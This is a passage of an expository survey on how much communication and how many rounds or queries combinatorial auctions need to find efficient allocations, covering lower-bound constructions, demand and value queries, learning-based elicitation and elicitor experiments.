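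Finding an exactly efficient allocation in one round can require more than polynomial communication, even with two bidders whose valuations are gross substitutes. Bidder 1's rival might have no use for some bundle T, value one further item at x, and place a very high value on every other item. In the efficient allocation, bidder 1 gets T, and she also gets the further item if it adds more than x to her value. A seller with her message could find the efficient allocation for every such rival and so work out her entire valuation. Her message must therefore encode all of it, which takes more than polynomially many bits. With several rounds, the search for item prices needs only polynomial communication.

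### How much each further round adds

The procedure from the example can run for any number of rounds. In each round, every bidder without an item names a random acceptable item that is still available. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that r rounds guarantee a share of about 1/N^(1/(r+1)). For a million bidders, ignoring constant factors, the share is 1/1,000 after one round, 1/100 after two and 1/10 after five. A bidder is likely to fail in every round only if other bidders keep taking most of her remaining options, in which case the seller has given out many items.

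After about log N rounds, the guaranteed share no longer shrinks as the market grows. Adding prices can bring the share as close to 1 as the seller likes. The process then becomes a rising auction in which all bidders without an item bid at the same time, each on a random one of the cheapest items on her list. For any fixed price step, the number of rounds again grows with log N, whereas it can grow in proportion to N in the usual rising auction, where bidders act one at a time. *Scalable Auction Algorithms for Bipartite Maximum Matching Problems* (2023) extends the fast version to bidders who value their acceptable items differently, a case Dobzinski and colleagues had left open.

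### Hard cases inside larger ones

*Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (Alon, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proved the first lower bound for more than one round. When each bidder wants only one item, no protocol with r rounds can guarantee a share of the optimal welfare above about 1/N^(1/5^(r+1)). This holds even if the number of bits allowed in each message is N raised to a small power that shrinks exponentially as r grows. Guaranteeing a share that does not shrink as the market grows therefore takes at least about log log N rounds.

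Their construction starts with a case for zero rounds. Each bidder accepts exactly one item, which no other bidder accepts, and a seller who has heard nothing can only guess. To make a case that is hard for one more round, they take many copies of the previous case, each with its own bidders and items, and add some groups of items that all the bidders share. Each bidder accepts as many items in every shared group as in her own copy, so she can't tell which group is her own copy. The shared items are too few to satisfy many bidders, so most of the welfare has to come from the separate copies. But a bidder's short message is divided among so many groups that it conveys almost nothing about her own copy. After the first round, the bidders still face the previous case, with one round fewer to solve it.

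The formal argument is called *round elimination*. Suppose a protocol with r rounds found a good allocation in the large case. Bidders in the smaller case could treat their case as one of the copies inside the large one, make up the first round of messages without looking at their own lists, and start the protocol from the second round. That would give them a good protocol with r − 1 rounds. Repeating this would eventually produce a protocol that finds a good allocation with no communication, which is impossible.

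Each extra round in the proof raises the number of bidders to the fifth power. With ten-bit messages, the one-round case has 10^25 bidders and the two-round case has 10^125. The theorem establishes that the number of rounds must keep growing with the market, but it implies nothing about markets of any realistic size.

*A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness* (Braverman and Oshman, 2017) raised the lower bound on the number of rounds needed for an allocation close to the maximum from about log log N to about log N / log log N. *Bipartite Matching with Few Rounds of Demand Queries* (Mehra, Mukhopadhyay and Shah, 2026) gives sharper results for questions in which the seller shows a bidder an ordering of the items and she names the first acceptable one. If the seller can ask roughly N such questions per round, the best guaranteed share of the maximum after r rounds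 lies between about r/N^(1/(r+1)) and r/N^(1/(2r)).

Mehra and colleagues' hard case sorts items by popularity. For two rounds and a million bidders, it has about 31,600 items that everyone accepts and another 31,600 that about 1,000 bidders each accept. The remaining 937,000 items have one interested bidder each on average. If bidders name acceptable items at random, nearly all the first answers come from the most popular group and most of the second from the middle group. After two rounds about 90,000 bidders have an item, although more than half a million could. A third round would reach the largest group. Mehra and colleagues prove that no choice of orderings does much better in cases like this, even though each answer also reveals that the bidder rejects every item ahead of the one she names.

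They also show that these questions need about log N / log log N rounds to guarantee a share that does not shrink with N, and that this many rounds are enough for any share below 1/2. Alon and colleagues had believed that log N rounds were necessary. The improvement comes from a better analysis of the old procedure of naming random items. Without random choices, the number of rounds rises to about √N.

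### Bidders who value bundles

A bidder who wants only one item could still send her whole list. For bidders with XOS or subadditive valuations, a full report is exponentially long, so extra rounds can make it possible to find a good allocation when one round is not enough.

Dobzinski and colleagues again use contested items to hide the useful part of each valuation. In a small version of their construction, 1,000 bidders compete for 11,000 items, of which 1,000 are contested. Each bidder cares about the contested items and 100 others. She has a very long list of ten-item bundles, and her value for the items she receives is the largest number of them that appear together in one listed bundle. One bundle on her list contains only items from her 100 others. The rest are drawn at random from all 1,100, so they consist mostly of contested items.

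Giving each bidder her uncontested bundle, and settling any overlaps, would yield about 6,300. In one round, the bidders can all report which items they care about, so the seller can tell which are contested. But he doesn't know which ten of a bidder's other 100 items form her bundle, and ten chosen blindly would include only about one of them. The bidder knows the bundles, but she can't tell which items are contested until she has seen the other reports. She can then name the right bundle in a second round.

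By the general theorem, one round cannot guarantee a share above about 1/L^(1/4) unless messages are exponentially long. Dobzinski and colleagues also found a one-round protocol in which each bidder reports a collection of valuable bundles that do not overlap. It guarantees a share of about 1/L^(1/3), which is larger than the 1/√L limit on how precisely a short message can summarize a whole valuation.

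In *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction*, Sepehr Assadi extended the lower bound to any number of rounds. With polynomial-length messages, no r-round protocol can guarantee an estimate of the maximum welfare to within a factor smaller than about L^(1/(2r+1))/r. The result also limits protocols that find allocations, because they can estimate the welfare by using one more round to ask bidders what their bundles are worth. Guaranteeing a share of the maximum welfare that doesn't shrink as L grows therefore takes at least about log L / log log L rounds.

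Assadi also hides a smaller hard case among decoys, but lets the decoys overlap. Because an XOS valuation can list exponentially many bundles, an auction only polynomially larger than the hidden case can contain exponentially many decoys. The hard cases therefore grow much more slowly with each added round than those of Alon and colleagues. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, the formula limits the share of the optimal welfare to 1% for one round, 13% for two and 42% for three.

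The table compares the results, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Bidders and message limit | Rounds | Upper limit on the guaranteed share | Share achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One item each; very short messages | 1 | 1/√N (Dobzinski and colleagues) | 1/√N (Dobzinski and colleagues) |
| One item each; very short messages | r | 1/N^(1/5^(r+1)) (Alon and colleagues) | 1/N^(1/(r+1)) (Dobzinski and colleagues) |
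| One item each; about N demand questions per round | r | r/N^(1/(2r)) (Mehra and colleagues) | r/N^(1/(r+1)) (Mehra and colleagues) |
| XOS or subadditive; polynomial messages | 1 | 1/L^(1/4) (Dobzinski and colleagues) | 1/L^(1/3) (Dobzinski and colleagues) |
| XOS or subadditive; polynomial messages | r | r/L^(1/(2r+1)), for estimating welfare (Assadi) | 1/(r × L^(1/(r+1))) (Dobzinski and colleagues) |

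The omitted factors can be large. For subadditive bidders in r rounds, the guaranteed share is also divided by the cube of log L, which is about 8,000 for a million items. These formulas show how the share changes as auctions grow, but they are little help in working out how many rounds a particular auction needs.

All the lower bounds also depend on correlated valuations, since the bidders' lists must share the same contested items. If subadditive valuations are instead drawn independently from known distributions, one round can be enough. Dobzinski and colleagues describe a result by Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier in which each bidder uses the distributions to choose a bid for every item, and giving each item to its highest bidder achieves half the maximum welfare on average. The bidders' prior knowledge replaces some of the information they would otherwise need from a first round.

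### Rounds and the exponential bound

The exponential bound for general valuations holds for any number of rounds, because it applies even to the announcement of an oracle who knows every bidder's valuation. With two bidders, extra rounds can reduce the numbers needed for exact efficiency by at most half, since any method requires at least as many numbers as one bidder's full valuation, and both bidders can report their full valuations in a single round.

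For subadditive bidders, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee more than 1/2 of the optimal welfare, however many rounds it uses. The known protocol that guarantees 1/2 takes polynomially many rounds. Assadi's theorem shows that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds and polynomial-length messages can keep that guarantee as the auction grows.

When bidders each want only one item, the total communication can be small even if one round is not enough. An oracle can prove that an allocation satisfies as many bidders as possible by announcing the allocation and prices of 1 for scarce items and 0 for the rest, which takes about N log N bits. According to *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (2022), bidders can find such an allocation in about N rounds with a total of N bits, up to logarithmic factors.

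## Kinds of question, and deciding without learning everything

A protocol can let bidders send any message, but most practical auctions limit them to answering a few standard kinds of question. Take bidder 2, who values Easton at 7, Weston at 6 and the pair at 9. Suppose the seller knows only that these values are whole numbers from 0 to 15.

| Kind | Sample question | Answer | Bits in the answer |
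| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value query | What is Easton worth to you? | 7 | 4 |
| Demand query | What would you buy if Easton cost 4 and Weston cost 2? | Weston only | 2 (one per item) |
| Order query | Which is worth more to you, Easton or Weston? | Easton | 1 |
| Bound query | Is the pair worth at least 8 to you? | Yes | 1 |
| Rank query | Which bundle is your second favourite? | Easton only | 2 (one per item) |

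He answers the demand query with Weston because it would gain him 6 − 2 = 4, while Easton and the pair would each gain him only 3.

A short answer can take a lot of work, as with Segal's odd-or-even question. A bidder needs an exact figure to answer a value query, but a rough estimate is enough for a bound query unless the true value is close to the bound. An order query takes no work if one bundle contains the other, but two unrelated bundles of similar value may both need careful study. Order answers are more useful when combined with bounds. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* describes a program that stores both. If a bidder prefers Easton to Weston and Weston is worth at least 5, the program can infer that Easton is also worth at least 5.

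Rank and demand queries can be the hardest to answer. A bidder's favourite bundle is always the full set, but she may have to compare every bundle to name her thousandth favourite, or her favourite at given prices. A bidder with an additive valuation can answer a demand query easily by taking each item that is worth more to her than its price. For submodular valuations, *Demand Queries with Preprocessing* (Feige and Jozeph, 2014) notes that finding even an approximately best bundle is NP-hard. It shows that a bidder can do better if she spends exponential time analysing her own valuation before she hears any prices.

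### Demand queries against value queries

A seller can find the value of any bundle using only demand queries. To learn what the pair is worth to bidder 2, the seller first sets the price of Weston too high for him to buy it and varies the price of Easton. Bidder 2 refuses Easton at 7.5 but buys it at 3.5, 5.5 and 6.5, so it is worth 7 to him. The seller then makes Easton free and varies the price of Weston. Bidder 2 refuses to add Weston at 7.5, 3.5 and 2.5 but adds it at 1.5, so it adds 2 and the pair is worth 9.

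Replacing that one value query took eight demand queries. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that L × t demand queries are always enough for a bundle of L items whose value takes t bits, or 400 queries for 40 items and ten-bit values. A seller who asks enough demand queries could therefore recover a whole valuation from them alone.

Replacing demand queries with value queries can be impractical. In Blumrosen and Nisan's example, bidder 1 values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle of half the items, which is worth 2 more. The seller knows that bidder 2 values every non-empty bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The only efficient allocation gives bidder 1 her hidden bundle and bidder 2 the rest. If there are 40 items and the seller prices each at 2.01, bidder 1 loses money on every bundle but the hidden one, so she names it in reply to a single demand query. If he asks value queries instead,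 she answers 40 for every half-size bundle except the hidden one, and in the worst case he has to ask about nearly all 138 billion of them.

Demand queries are also powerful in combination with value queries. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) credits Noam Nisan with an example. If one of two bidders has an additive valuation, the seller asks her for the value of each item, then asks the other bidder what he would buy if those values were the prices. He chooses an item only when he gains more from it than she loses, so giving him the items he chooses and her the rest is efficient. This takes L + 1 questions for L items, however complicated his valuation is.

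Guaranteeing even a small share of the maximum welfare can take a huge number of value queries. Suppose 20 bidders compete for 1,000 items, and each needs a particular set of 50 that doesn't overlap with anyone else's. A bundle is worth 1 to a bidder if it contains her set or more than half of all the items, and 0 otherwise. The maximum welfare is 20, while selling everything as one lot yields 1. A value query about more than half the items always returns 1. A query about a smaller bundle returns 0 unless the bundle contains the bidder's whole set, which has a chance of at most 1 in 2^50 if the sets are random. By Blumrosen and Nisan's argument, guaranteeing any share above 1/20 takes about 10^15 value queries. Twenty demand queries would be enough, because at a price of 0.01 per item each bidder names exactly her own 50 items.

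Blumrosen and Nisan show that, in general, a polynomial number of value queries cannot guarantee a share of the optimal welfare better than about log L/L for L items, while demand queries can guarantee about 1/√L. For 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these shares are roughly a thousandth and a hundredth.

### From bits to questions

A lower bound on communication gives a lower bound on the number of questions. Only the answers count as communication, because the seller's next question depends only on the answers so far, and anyone who has heard them can work it out. If each answer has at most b bits, q questions yield at most q × b bits, so a problem that requires C bits of communication requires at least C/b questions.

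For two bidders with general valuations and 40 items, guaranteeing more than half the maximum welfare takes 138 billion bits of communication. A bidder answers a demand query by naming a bundle, which takes 40 bits, so the seller needs at least 3.4 billion demand queries, even if he quotes a separate price for every bundle. The proof of this bound uses valuations that assign each bundle a value of 0 or 1, so a value query yields only one bit and the seller needs 138 billion of them.

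A problem that takes little communication can still take an enormous number of standard questions. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, consider two bidders who each accept more than half of the ways to split the items evenly between them. At least one even split must then satisfy both, and the task is to find such a split.

Four items can be split evenly between two bidders in six ways. The seller sorts these splits into two groups of three and asks each bidder how many in each group they would accept. Suppose bidder 1 would accept one split in the first group and three in the second, and bidder 2 would accept two in each. The second group then has five acceptances for only three splits, so at least one of its splits must be acceptable to both bidders. The seller divides that group again and repeats the question until one split is left. For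 40 items this takes at most about 5,500 bits, and Nisan and Segal mention another protocol that needs only about 200.

With demand queries, the same task takes at least 69 billion questions in the worst case. A bidder who answers a demand query reveals one bundle she accepts, but not how many others she accepts. Until the seller has heard about nearly half of the possible bundles, the other bidder might still reject every split the seller has heard about. Value queries are no better. About 200,000 rank queries are enough, because the seller can use them to count acceptable bundles. But rank queries don't reveal how strongly a bidder wants something. With a single object for sale, every bidder ranks having it above not having it, so the seller can't find out who values it most.

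The 69 billion is a worst case that a seller may be able to avoid. If each bidder accepts at least two thirds of the splits, both will accept a random split with probability at least 1/3. Proposing random splits until both accept then takes at most six value queries on average, however many items there are.

### Learning a valuation and finding an allocation

A seller who asks value queries works much like a learner in computational learning theory, who tries to identify an unknown function by asking for its value at chosen points. Blum and colleagues compare the two tasks. The learner has to reproduce each valuation, while the seller only has to find a good allocation. Knowing every valuation exactly is enough to find the efficient allocation, so elicitation never takes more questions than exact learning, and it can take far fewer.

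Suppose a collector would pay 100 for a complete set of 40 items but no more than 50 for any 39 of them, while a dealer would pay at most 50 for the whole set. Splitting the items between them yields at most 50 + 50, so the seller can give the collector everything. To establish this, the seller needs 42 value queries, asking both bidders about the full set and the collector about each of the 40 bundles missing exactly one item. The collector's values for the remaining trillion bundles could be so irregular that they have no short description.

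Blum and colleagues call examples like this something of a cheat, because a valuation that takes long to write down must also take long to learn. They therefore constructed a class of valuations that all have short descriptions. Each bidder accepts any bundle with at least a certain number of items, except one particular bundle of exactly that size. To learn the valuation, the seller has to find the exception, which can take more than 131 billion value queries for 40 items.

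Finding an efficient allocation between two such bidders takes about ten questions. The seller finds bidder 1's minimum number of items by bisection, then finds two bundles of that size, T and T′, that she accepts. He asks bidder 2 whether he would accept everything outside T. If bidder 2 accepts, both are satisfied. If he refuses, the bundle may be too small for him, in which case no allocation can satisfy both. It may instead be his one exception, in which case he would accept everything outside T′. Giving T′ to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2 is efficient in both cases, so the seller doesn't need to know why bidder 2 refused.

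With other pairs of bidders, the seller cannot find the allocation without learning the valuation. Suppose 20 pairs of shoes are for sale as 40 separate shoes. Bidder 1 accepts any bundle containing a complete pair, as well as one secret bundle with one shoe from every pair. Asking about a bundle with a complete pair reveals nothing, and the answer for any other bundle is "no" unless it is the secret one, which is one of 1,048,576 possibilities. Dana Angluin used this kind of valuation to show that exact learning can be hard.

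If bidder 2 also wants a complete pair, the seller can give each bidder one pair without asking any questions. But if bidder 2 wants at least one shoe from every pair, giving bidder 1 a complete pair would leave bidder 2 unsatisfied. The seller can then satisfy both only by giving bidder 1 the secret bundle, which takes about half a million value queries on average to find. Bidder 1's valuation is the same in both auctions, so whether the seller has to learn it depends on what bidder 2 wants.

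In the hard case, bidder 2's valuation is the dual of bidder 1's without the secret bundle. Blum and colleagues study bidders who each accept any bundle that contains a bundle on their private list. The lists come from a class in which deleting an entry from any list gives another list in the class. They prove that if a seller can quickly find the best allocation between any bidder from such a class and the dual of any other, he can use this method to learn a bidder's list. He drafts a list, invents a rival whose valuation is the dual of the draft, and looks for an allocation that satisfies both bidders. Such an allocation gives the real bidder a bundle that she accepts but the draft misses. He removes items from it one at a time until she would refuse anything smaller, then adds the remaining bundle to the draft. When no allocation satisfies both bidders, the draft is complete. Elicitation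 for these pairs is therefore as hard as learning, up to polynomial factors, and learning is as hard as elicitation.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) applies the distinction outside auctions, to stakeholders who must all approve an AI system before its release. A proposal can be a random mixture of systems, and each stakeholder says only whether it meets her minimum standard. The procedure works out a stakeholder's exact standard only after she rejects the current proposal. When stakeholders greatly outnumber systems, a randomised version does this for only a small fraction of stakeholders on average.

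### Valuations that value queries can learn

Value queries are enough for some useful classes of valuation, including some with complements. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, by Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, describes one such class, Toolbox DNF, in which a bidder wants items as tools for separate tasks. Each task requires a particular set of tools and has its own value, and a bundle is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible.

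Suppose a drug company bids for four patents, a, b, c and d. It could make one product worth 3 from a and b, another worth 4 from b and c, and a third worth 2 from d alone. The seller knows none of this. He starts with all four patents and drops them one at a time, keeping a patent only if the remaining set would be worth zero without it. The patents he keeps are those needed for one product. He then repeats the search, each time subtracting the value of the products he has already found.

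| Bundle | Answer | From products already found | Left over | What the seller infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abcd | 9 | 0 | 9 | there is something to find |
| bcd | 6 | 0 | 6 | drop a |
| cd | 2 | 0 | 2 | drop b |
| d | 2 | 0 | 2 | d alone makes a product worth 2 |
| bd | 2 | 2 | 0 | keep c |
| bc | 4 | 0 | 4 | b and c make a product worth 4 |
| acd | 2 | 2 | 0 | keep b |
| abd | 5 | 2 | 3 | drop c |
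| ab | 3 | 0 | 3 | a and b make a product worth 3 |

The second search needs only two new questions because earlier answers cover the rest. For example, c and d together are worth 2, all of which comes from d, so the seller has to keep b. After the third search the products add up to 9, the value of all four patents, so there are no more to find. The method uses nine questions out of a possible fifteen, which is a modest saving, but with 40 patents and three products it takes at most 121 questions, compared with a trillion for a full report.

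Zinkevich and colleagues also study valuations that can be written as a tree-shaped formula in which each item appears only once. Their example is a shopping program that books a holiday. A trip to Hawaii is worth something only with both a flight and a hotel, the customer will use only the best flight and the best hotel, and she will go to only one destination. The formula therefore combines three operations: adding values, taking the highest, and requiring all parts to be present.

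When the formula uses only the first two operations, sum and maximum, the seller asks for the value of every item and every pair of items. If a pair is worth the sum of its parts, the branches containing the two items meet at a sum, and if it is worth only as much as the better item, they meet at a maximum. These answers determine the whole tree. For 40 items, that takes 820 questions. With the third operation included, the number of questions is still proportional to L². The method for sums and maxima also works when a bidder's values only approximately fit a formula. If they never differ from it by more than δ, the seller's estimate of a bundle's value is off by less than 6δ per item, plus δ. These methods require each item to appear only once in the formula. If items appear twice, learning the formula can take exponentially many value queries.

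Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm added further classes in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (2004), which Blum and colleagues summarise. In one class, items affect each other's values only in groups of at most k. With k = 2, the values of single items and pairs determine the values of all larger bundles, so 820 questions are again enough for 40 items. Santi and colleagues also show that if a seller can learn the valuations in each of two classes with polynomially many value queries, he can learn a valuation from either class without knowing which class it belongs to. He can run both methods and, if they produce different valuations, ask about a bundle whose value differs between them.

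They also found that some severely restricted classes of valuations still take exponentially many value queries to learn. This can happen because value queries may fail to find a valuation even when its description is short enough for the bidder to report easily. For example, a bidder could state Blumrosen and Nisan's hidden bundle in 40 bits.

All these methods learn one bidder's valuation without using anything the seller has heard from the others. Zinkevich and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the main idea of preference elicitation, which is to use one bidder's answers to decide what to ask another.

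### Using prices to test a guess

Item prices sometimes don't help the seller find a valuation, even one with a short description. Blum and colleagues arrange the items in a square grid, for example 1,600 items in 40 rows and 40 columns. Bidder 1 accepts any complete row, and bidder 2 any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the seller cannot give bidder 1 a row and bidder 2 a column. But each bidder also accepts one extra bundle, and a coin toss for each item decides which of the two extra bundles it belongs to. Finding this division takes more than 13 billion questions on average, even if the seller can mix value queries with demand queries. Prices rarely help because the extra bundle contains about 800 items and a row only 40, so bidder 1 almost always finds some row cheaper. Yet each bidder could describe their whole valuation by listing 41 bundles, which takes about 66,000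 bits.

If the seller can set a separate price for every bundle, this difficulty disappears. He charges 1 for any bundle that contains a complete row and nothing for any other, and bidder 1 immediately names her extra bundle. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, turn this idea into a general method.

They start from learning algorithms that use two kinds of question. One is the value query. The other, the equivalence query, presents a complete guess at the function and asks for a point at which it is wrong, if there is one. A bidder could hardly check a guess about a trillion values, so Lahaie and Parkes replace this question with an offer:

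1. The seller runs a learning algorithm for each bidder, asking value queries until every algorithm has a guess to test.
2. He computes an allocation that would be efficient if the guesses were right, along with supporting prices for it.
3. He offers each bidder her bundle and shows her the price list. She either accepts or names a bundle she would rather buy.
4. If everyone accepts, he stops. If someone names another bundle, he asks for her values for both bundles and passes any error to her algorithm, which revises its guess.

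When everyone accepts, the allocation is efficient even if many of the seller's guesses are wrong, because the prices support it for the bidders' true valuations. When a bidder rejects the offered bundle because she prefers another, the seller must have guessed her value wrong for at least one of the two. He chose prices at which the offered bundle would be at least as good for her as any other if his guesses were right.

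Suppose three items, a, b and c, are for sale. Bidder 1 values any bundle containing a and b at 10, and any other bundle containing c at 2. Bidder 2 values any bundle containing c at 6, and any other bundle containing a at 1. The seller first guesses that everything is worthless, so he sets all prices to zero and offers each bidder nothing. Bidder 1 asks for a and b instead, and bidder 2 asks for c. Using value queries, the seller learns that a and b are worth 10 together and nothing separately to bidder 1, and that c is worth 6 to bidder 2. Under these new guesses the bidders do not compete, so the seller leaves all prices at zero. He offers a and b to bidder 1 and c to bidder 2, and both accept. He never learns that c alone is worth 2 to bidder 1, or that a alone is worth 1 to bidder 2.

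The result depends on his choice of prices. If he had charged bidder 1 her guessed values, a and b would have cost 10 and c alone would have cost nothing. She would have asked for c, and he would have learned a value he did not need. Lahaie and Parkes conjecture that bidders generally reveal the least under the lowest supporting prices, but they did not test this.

When bidders have private lists of bundles, each rejection leads the seller to discover a new entry on a bidder's list, after at most about one value query per item. The grid auction therefore takes at most 82 rejected offers and about 131,000 value queries, instead of more than 13 billion questions. The price lists are also short, because the seller can state each one by giving his current guess and a single number to subtract from it.

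Lahaie and Parkes let the number of questions grow polynomially with both the number of items and the written length of the bidders' valuations, so their result is consistent with the exponential bound for general valuations. They concede that bidders could achieve a similar guarantee by reporting everything at once in the same notation. With their method, though, bidders answer questions instead of writing out their valuations, and the seller can often stop early. Accepting an offer can still be hard, because a bidder has to be sure that no other bundle is better at the stated prices. The seller also has to solve a new allocation problem before each offer, which may be hard too.

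The notation also matters. A bidder who values 40 items at 1 each must list about a trillion bundles, but can express the same valuation as a polynomial with 40 terms. A bidder who wants any single item needs to list only 40 bundles, but would need about a trillion terms in a polynomial. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that listing bundle prices can require exponentially more communication than using item prices. In their example, each item is worth 3 to both bidders, and each bidder may value one particular bundle at 1 or 2 more. A seller who sets item prices just above 3 finds those bundles immediately, but one who must list bundle prices explicitly needs exponentially long lists, or exponentially many of them, to find the efficient allocation.

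## Procedures that stop before the valuations are complete

Lahaie and Parkes's method stops as soon as every bidder accepts an offer. A seller can also stop early without quoting prices by using an *elicitor*, a program that chooses each question based on the answers so far. It stops when the answers prove that some allocation is efficient. Such a set of answers is called a *certificate*. Conen and Sandholm proposed the idea in *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (2001), and Benoît Hudson and Tuomas Sandholm tested it the following year in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*.

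### Limits and dominated allocations

The elicitor starts with a list of all N^L ways to divide the items among the bidders. It also keeps a lower and an upper limit on each bidder's value for each bundle. Adding items never lowers a bundle's value (the rule of *free disposal*), so when a bidder's answer sets a lower limit for one bundle, that limit also applies to every bundle containing it. An upper limit on a bundle also applies to every bundle inside it.

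The elicitor then adds up the limits for each allocation. If the lowest possible total of one allocation is at least as high as the highest possible total of another, the first *dominates* the second, and the elicitor discards the second. It asks another question, updates the limits and discards again, never asking a question whose answer it can already infer. It stops when only one allocation is left, or when it knows the exact totals of all that remain, which must then be equal. The patent on the method, *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Sandholm and Conen, 2010), also lets the elicitor stop when the remaining totals are close enough together and treat a bidder's silence as an answer.

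Hudson and Sandholm give an example with two bidders and two items, a and b. Bidder 1 values a at 4, b at 3 and the pair at 8. Bidder 2 values a at 1, b at 6 and the pair at 9. The table shows the limits after each answer in one possible sequence of value queries.

| Question and answer | Bidder 1: a | Bidder 1: b | Bidder 1: ab | Bidder 2: a | Bidder 2: b | Bidder 2: ab | Allocation discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
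| Bidder 1, ab: 8 | 0–8 | 0–8 | 8 | 0 or more | 0 or more | 0 or more | none |
| Bidder 2, ab: 9 | 0–8 | 0–8 | 8 | 0–9 | 0–9 | 9 | both items to bidder 1 |
| Bidder 1, a: 4 | 4 | 0–8 | 8 | 0–9 | 0–9 | 9 | none |
| Bidder 2, b: 6 | 4 | 0–8 | 8 | 0–9 | 6 | 9 | both items to bidder 2 |
| Bidder 2, a: 1 | 4 | 0–8 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 9 | b to bidder 1, a to bidder 2 |

After the fourth answer, the elicitor knows that giving a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 2 yields 10, which beats the 9 from giving both to bidder 2. The reverse split could still yield as much as 8 + 9 = 17. The fifth answer lowers that maximum to 8 + 1 = 9, which is less than 10, so the elicitor stops without asking what b alone is worth to bidder 1.

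If the elicitor had asked about that value fifth, it would have needed all six values, because the answer, 3, would have left the reverse split with a possible total of 3 + 9 = 12. It didn't need an exact answer to the fifth question it did ask. If bidder 2 had said only that a was worth at most 2 to him, the reverse split could have yielded at most 10, which is no better than the allocation already found.

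The final upper limits also serve as supporting prices. If bidder 1 faces prices of 4, 8 and 8 for a, b and the pair, and bidder 2 faces 1, 6 and 9, neither bidder can gain by buying any bundle. The chosen allocation raises 10, and the other three allocations raise 8, 9 and 9.

In the example of the two phone licences, an elicitor that uses only exact value queries has to ask for all six values. The best allocation gives both licences to bidder 1, for a total value of 12. The elicitor can't rule out either way of splitting them until it has asked each bidder for the value of the licence that bidder would receive. The two splits involve all four single-licence values, and the elicitor also needs both bidders' values for the pair.

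### Searching through ranked bundles

*Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2002) describes a search that uses rank and value queries to work down from the bidders' favourite bundles. It starts with the combination that gives every bidder her favourite, which is normally impossible because they all want the full set. From any impossible combination, the search can move one bidder down to her next favourite bundle. At each step it checks the combination with the highest total value among those it has reached but not yet checked, and it stops at the first one that gives no item to more than one bidder.

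In the example, the search checks five combinations.

| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Total | Possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | ab | 17 | no |
| ab | b | 14 | no |
| a | ab | 13 | no |
| b | ab | 12 | no |
| a | b | 10 | yes |

The first possible combination the search reaches is efficient because moving a bidder down her ranking never raises the total, so every combination it hasn't reached is worth no more than one it has. But to be sure of always taking the highest total next, the search needs all six values in this example, one more than the elicitor that discards allocations needs.

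### What the optimality theorems count

Conen and Sandholm prove two theorems about the minimum such a search must do. Both apply to deterministic algorithms that always find an efficient allocation and learn about combinations only by moving down the rankings, finding totals and checking whether combinations are possible.

The first theorem is that no such algorithm needs fewer checks in every auction than every version of the search described above. (The versions differ in how they break ties.) A correct algorithm has to check every combination with a higher total than the final allocation, because any of them would be a better answer if it were possible. Apart from ties, the search checks only those combinations and the final one. Hudson and Sandholm take the theorem to mean that no search of this kind can guarantee fewer questions, but as stated it limits only the checks.

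The second theorem concerns an algorithm that first uses the rankings to find every possible allocation that no other possible allocation beats for all bidders at once, and then compares their totals. No algorithm that obtains totals only for possible allocations needs fewer of them. In the example, this algorithm compares the totals of 8 and 9 for giving everything to one bidder with the total of 10 for the efficient split. The rankings rule out the reverse split because bidder 1 prefers a to b and bidder 2 prefers b to a, so the algorithm needs only four bundle values.

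The theorem does not count the queries needed to obtain those rankings. But rank queries are among the hardest to answer, which is why Hudson and Sandholm call them "somewhat unrealistic." The theorem also doesn't cover an elicitor that asks for bounds instead of exact values. Conen and Sandholm therefore show only that their algorithm makes the best use of exact values when the rank queries are not counted.

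Even then, the algorithm may need N^L totals. The worst case occurs when all bidders have additive valuations and value every item equally, so every full allocation ties. With two bidders and ten items, the algorithm needs 1,024 totals, although each bidder could describe her whole valuation with a single number.

### Test auctions

Hudson and Sandholm had no real valuations to test their elicitors on. Bidding data from combinatorial auctions were not public, and would have included only the bundles that people chose to bid on. Existing programs for generating test auctions gave each bidder only a few bids, which leaves little to elicit, so Hudson and Sandholm wrote their own. For each bidder, their program takes the bundles in random order and assigns each a random whole-number value between its current limits, up to ten million. It then updates the limits on the other bundles. The resulting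 valuations contain both complements and substitutes.

One set of experiments kept the number of bidders at two and varied the number of items. Another kept the number of items at four and varied the number of bidders from two to six. Each average covers only ten auctions, but every policy was tested on the same ten.

In auctions with up to twelve items, the rank search used a smaller share of the possible questions as the number of items grew, but its advantage shrank as the number of bidders grew. Hudson and Sandholm suggest that this is because the search has to work through too many impossible combinations of ranks. With four items, 16 of the 256 combinations are possible allocations when there are two bidders, but only 1,296 of nearly 17 million are when there are six.

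They then compared several ways for the other kind of elicitor to choose its next question. The simplest was to ask for a random value that it couldn't already infer, but this elicited nearly all the values. A much better policy was to ask each bidder only about *allocatable* bundles, meaning those that the bidder receives in at least one allocation still on the list.

| Kind of question and policy | Items | Average cost | Cost of full revelation | Share |
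| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values, chosen at random | 10 | nearly everything | 2,046 | close to 100% |
| Values, allocatable bundles only | 10 | 361 | 2,046 | 17.6% |
| The same, alternating with order queries | 10 | 324 | 2,046 | 15.8% |
| Limits | 8 | 230 | 1,020 | 22.5% |
| Limits, alternating with order queries | 8 | 172 | 1,020 | 16.9% |

All these figures are for two bidders and count an order query as a tenth of a value query. That weight is an assumption, and order queries would save more if it were lower and less if it were higher.

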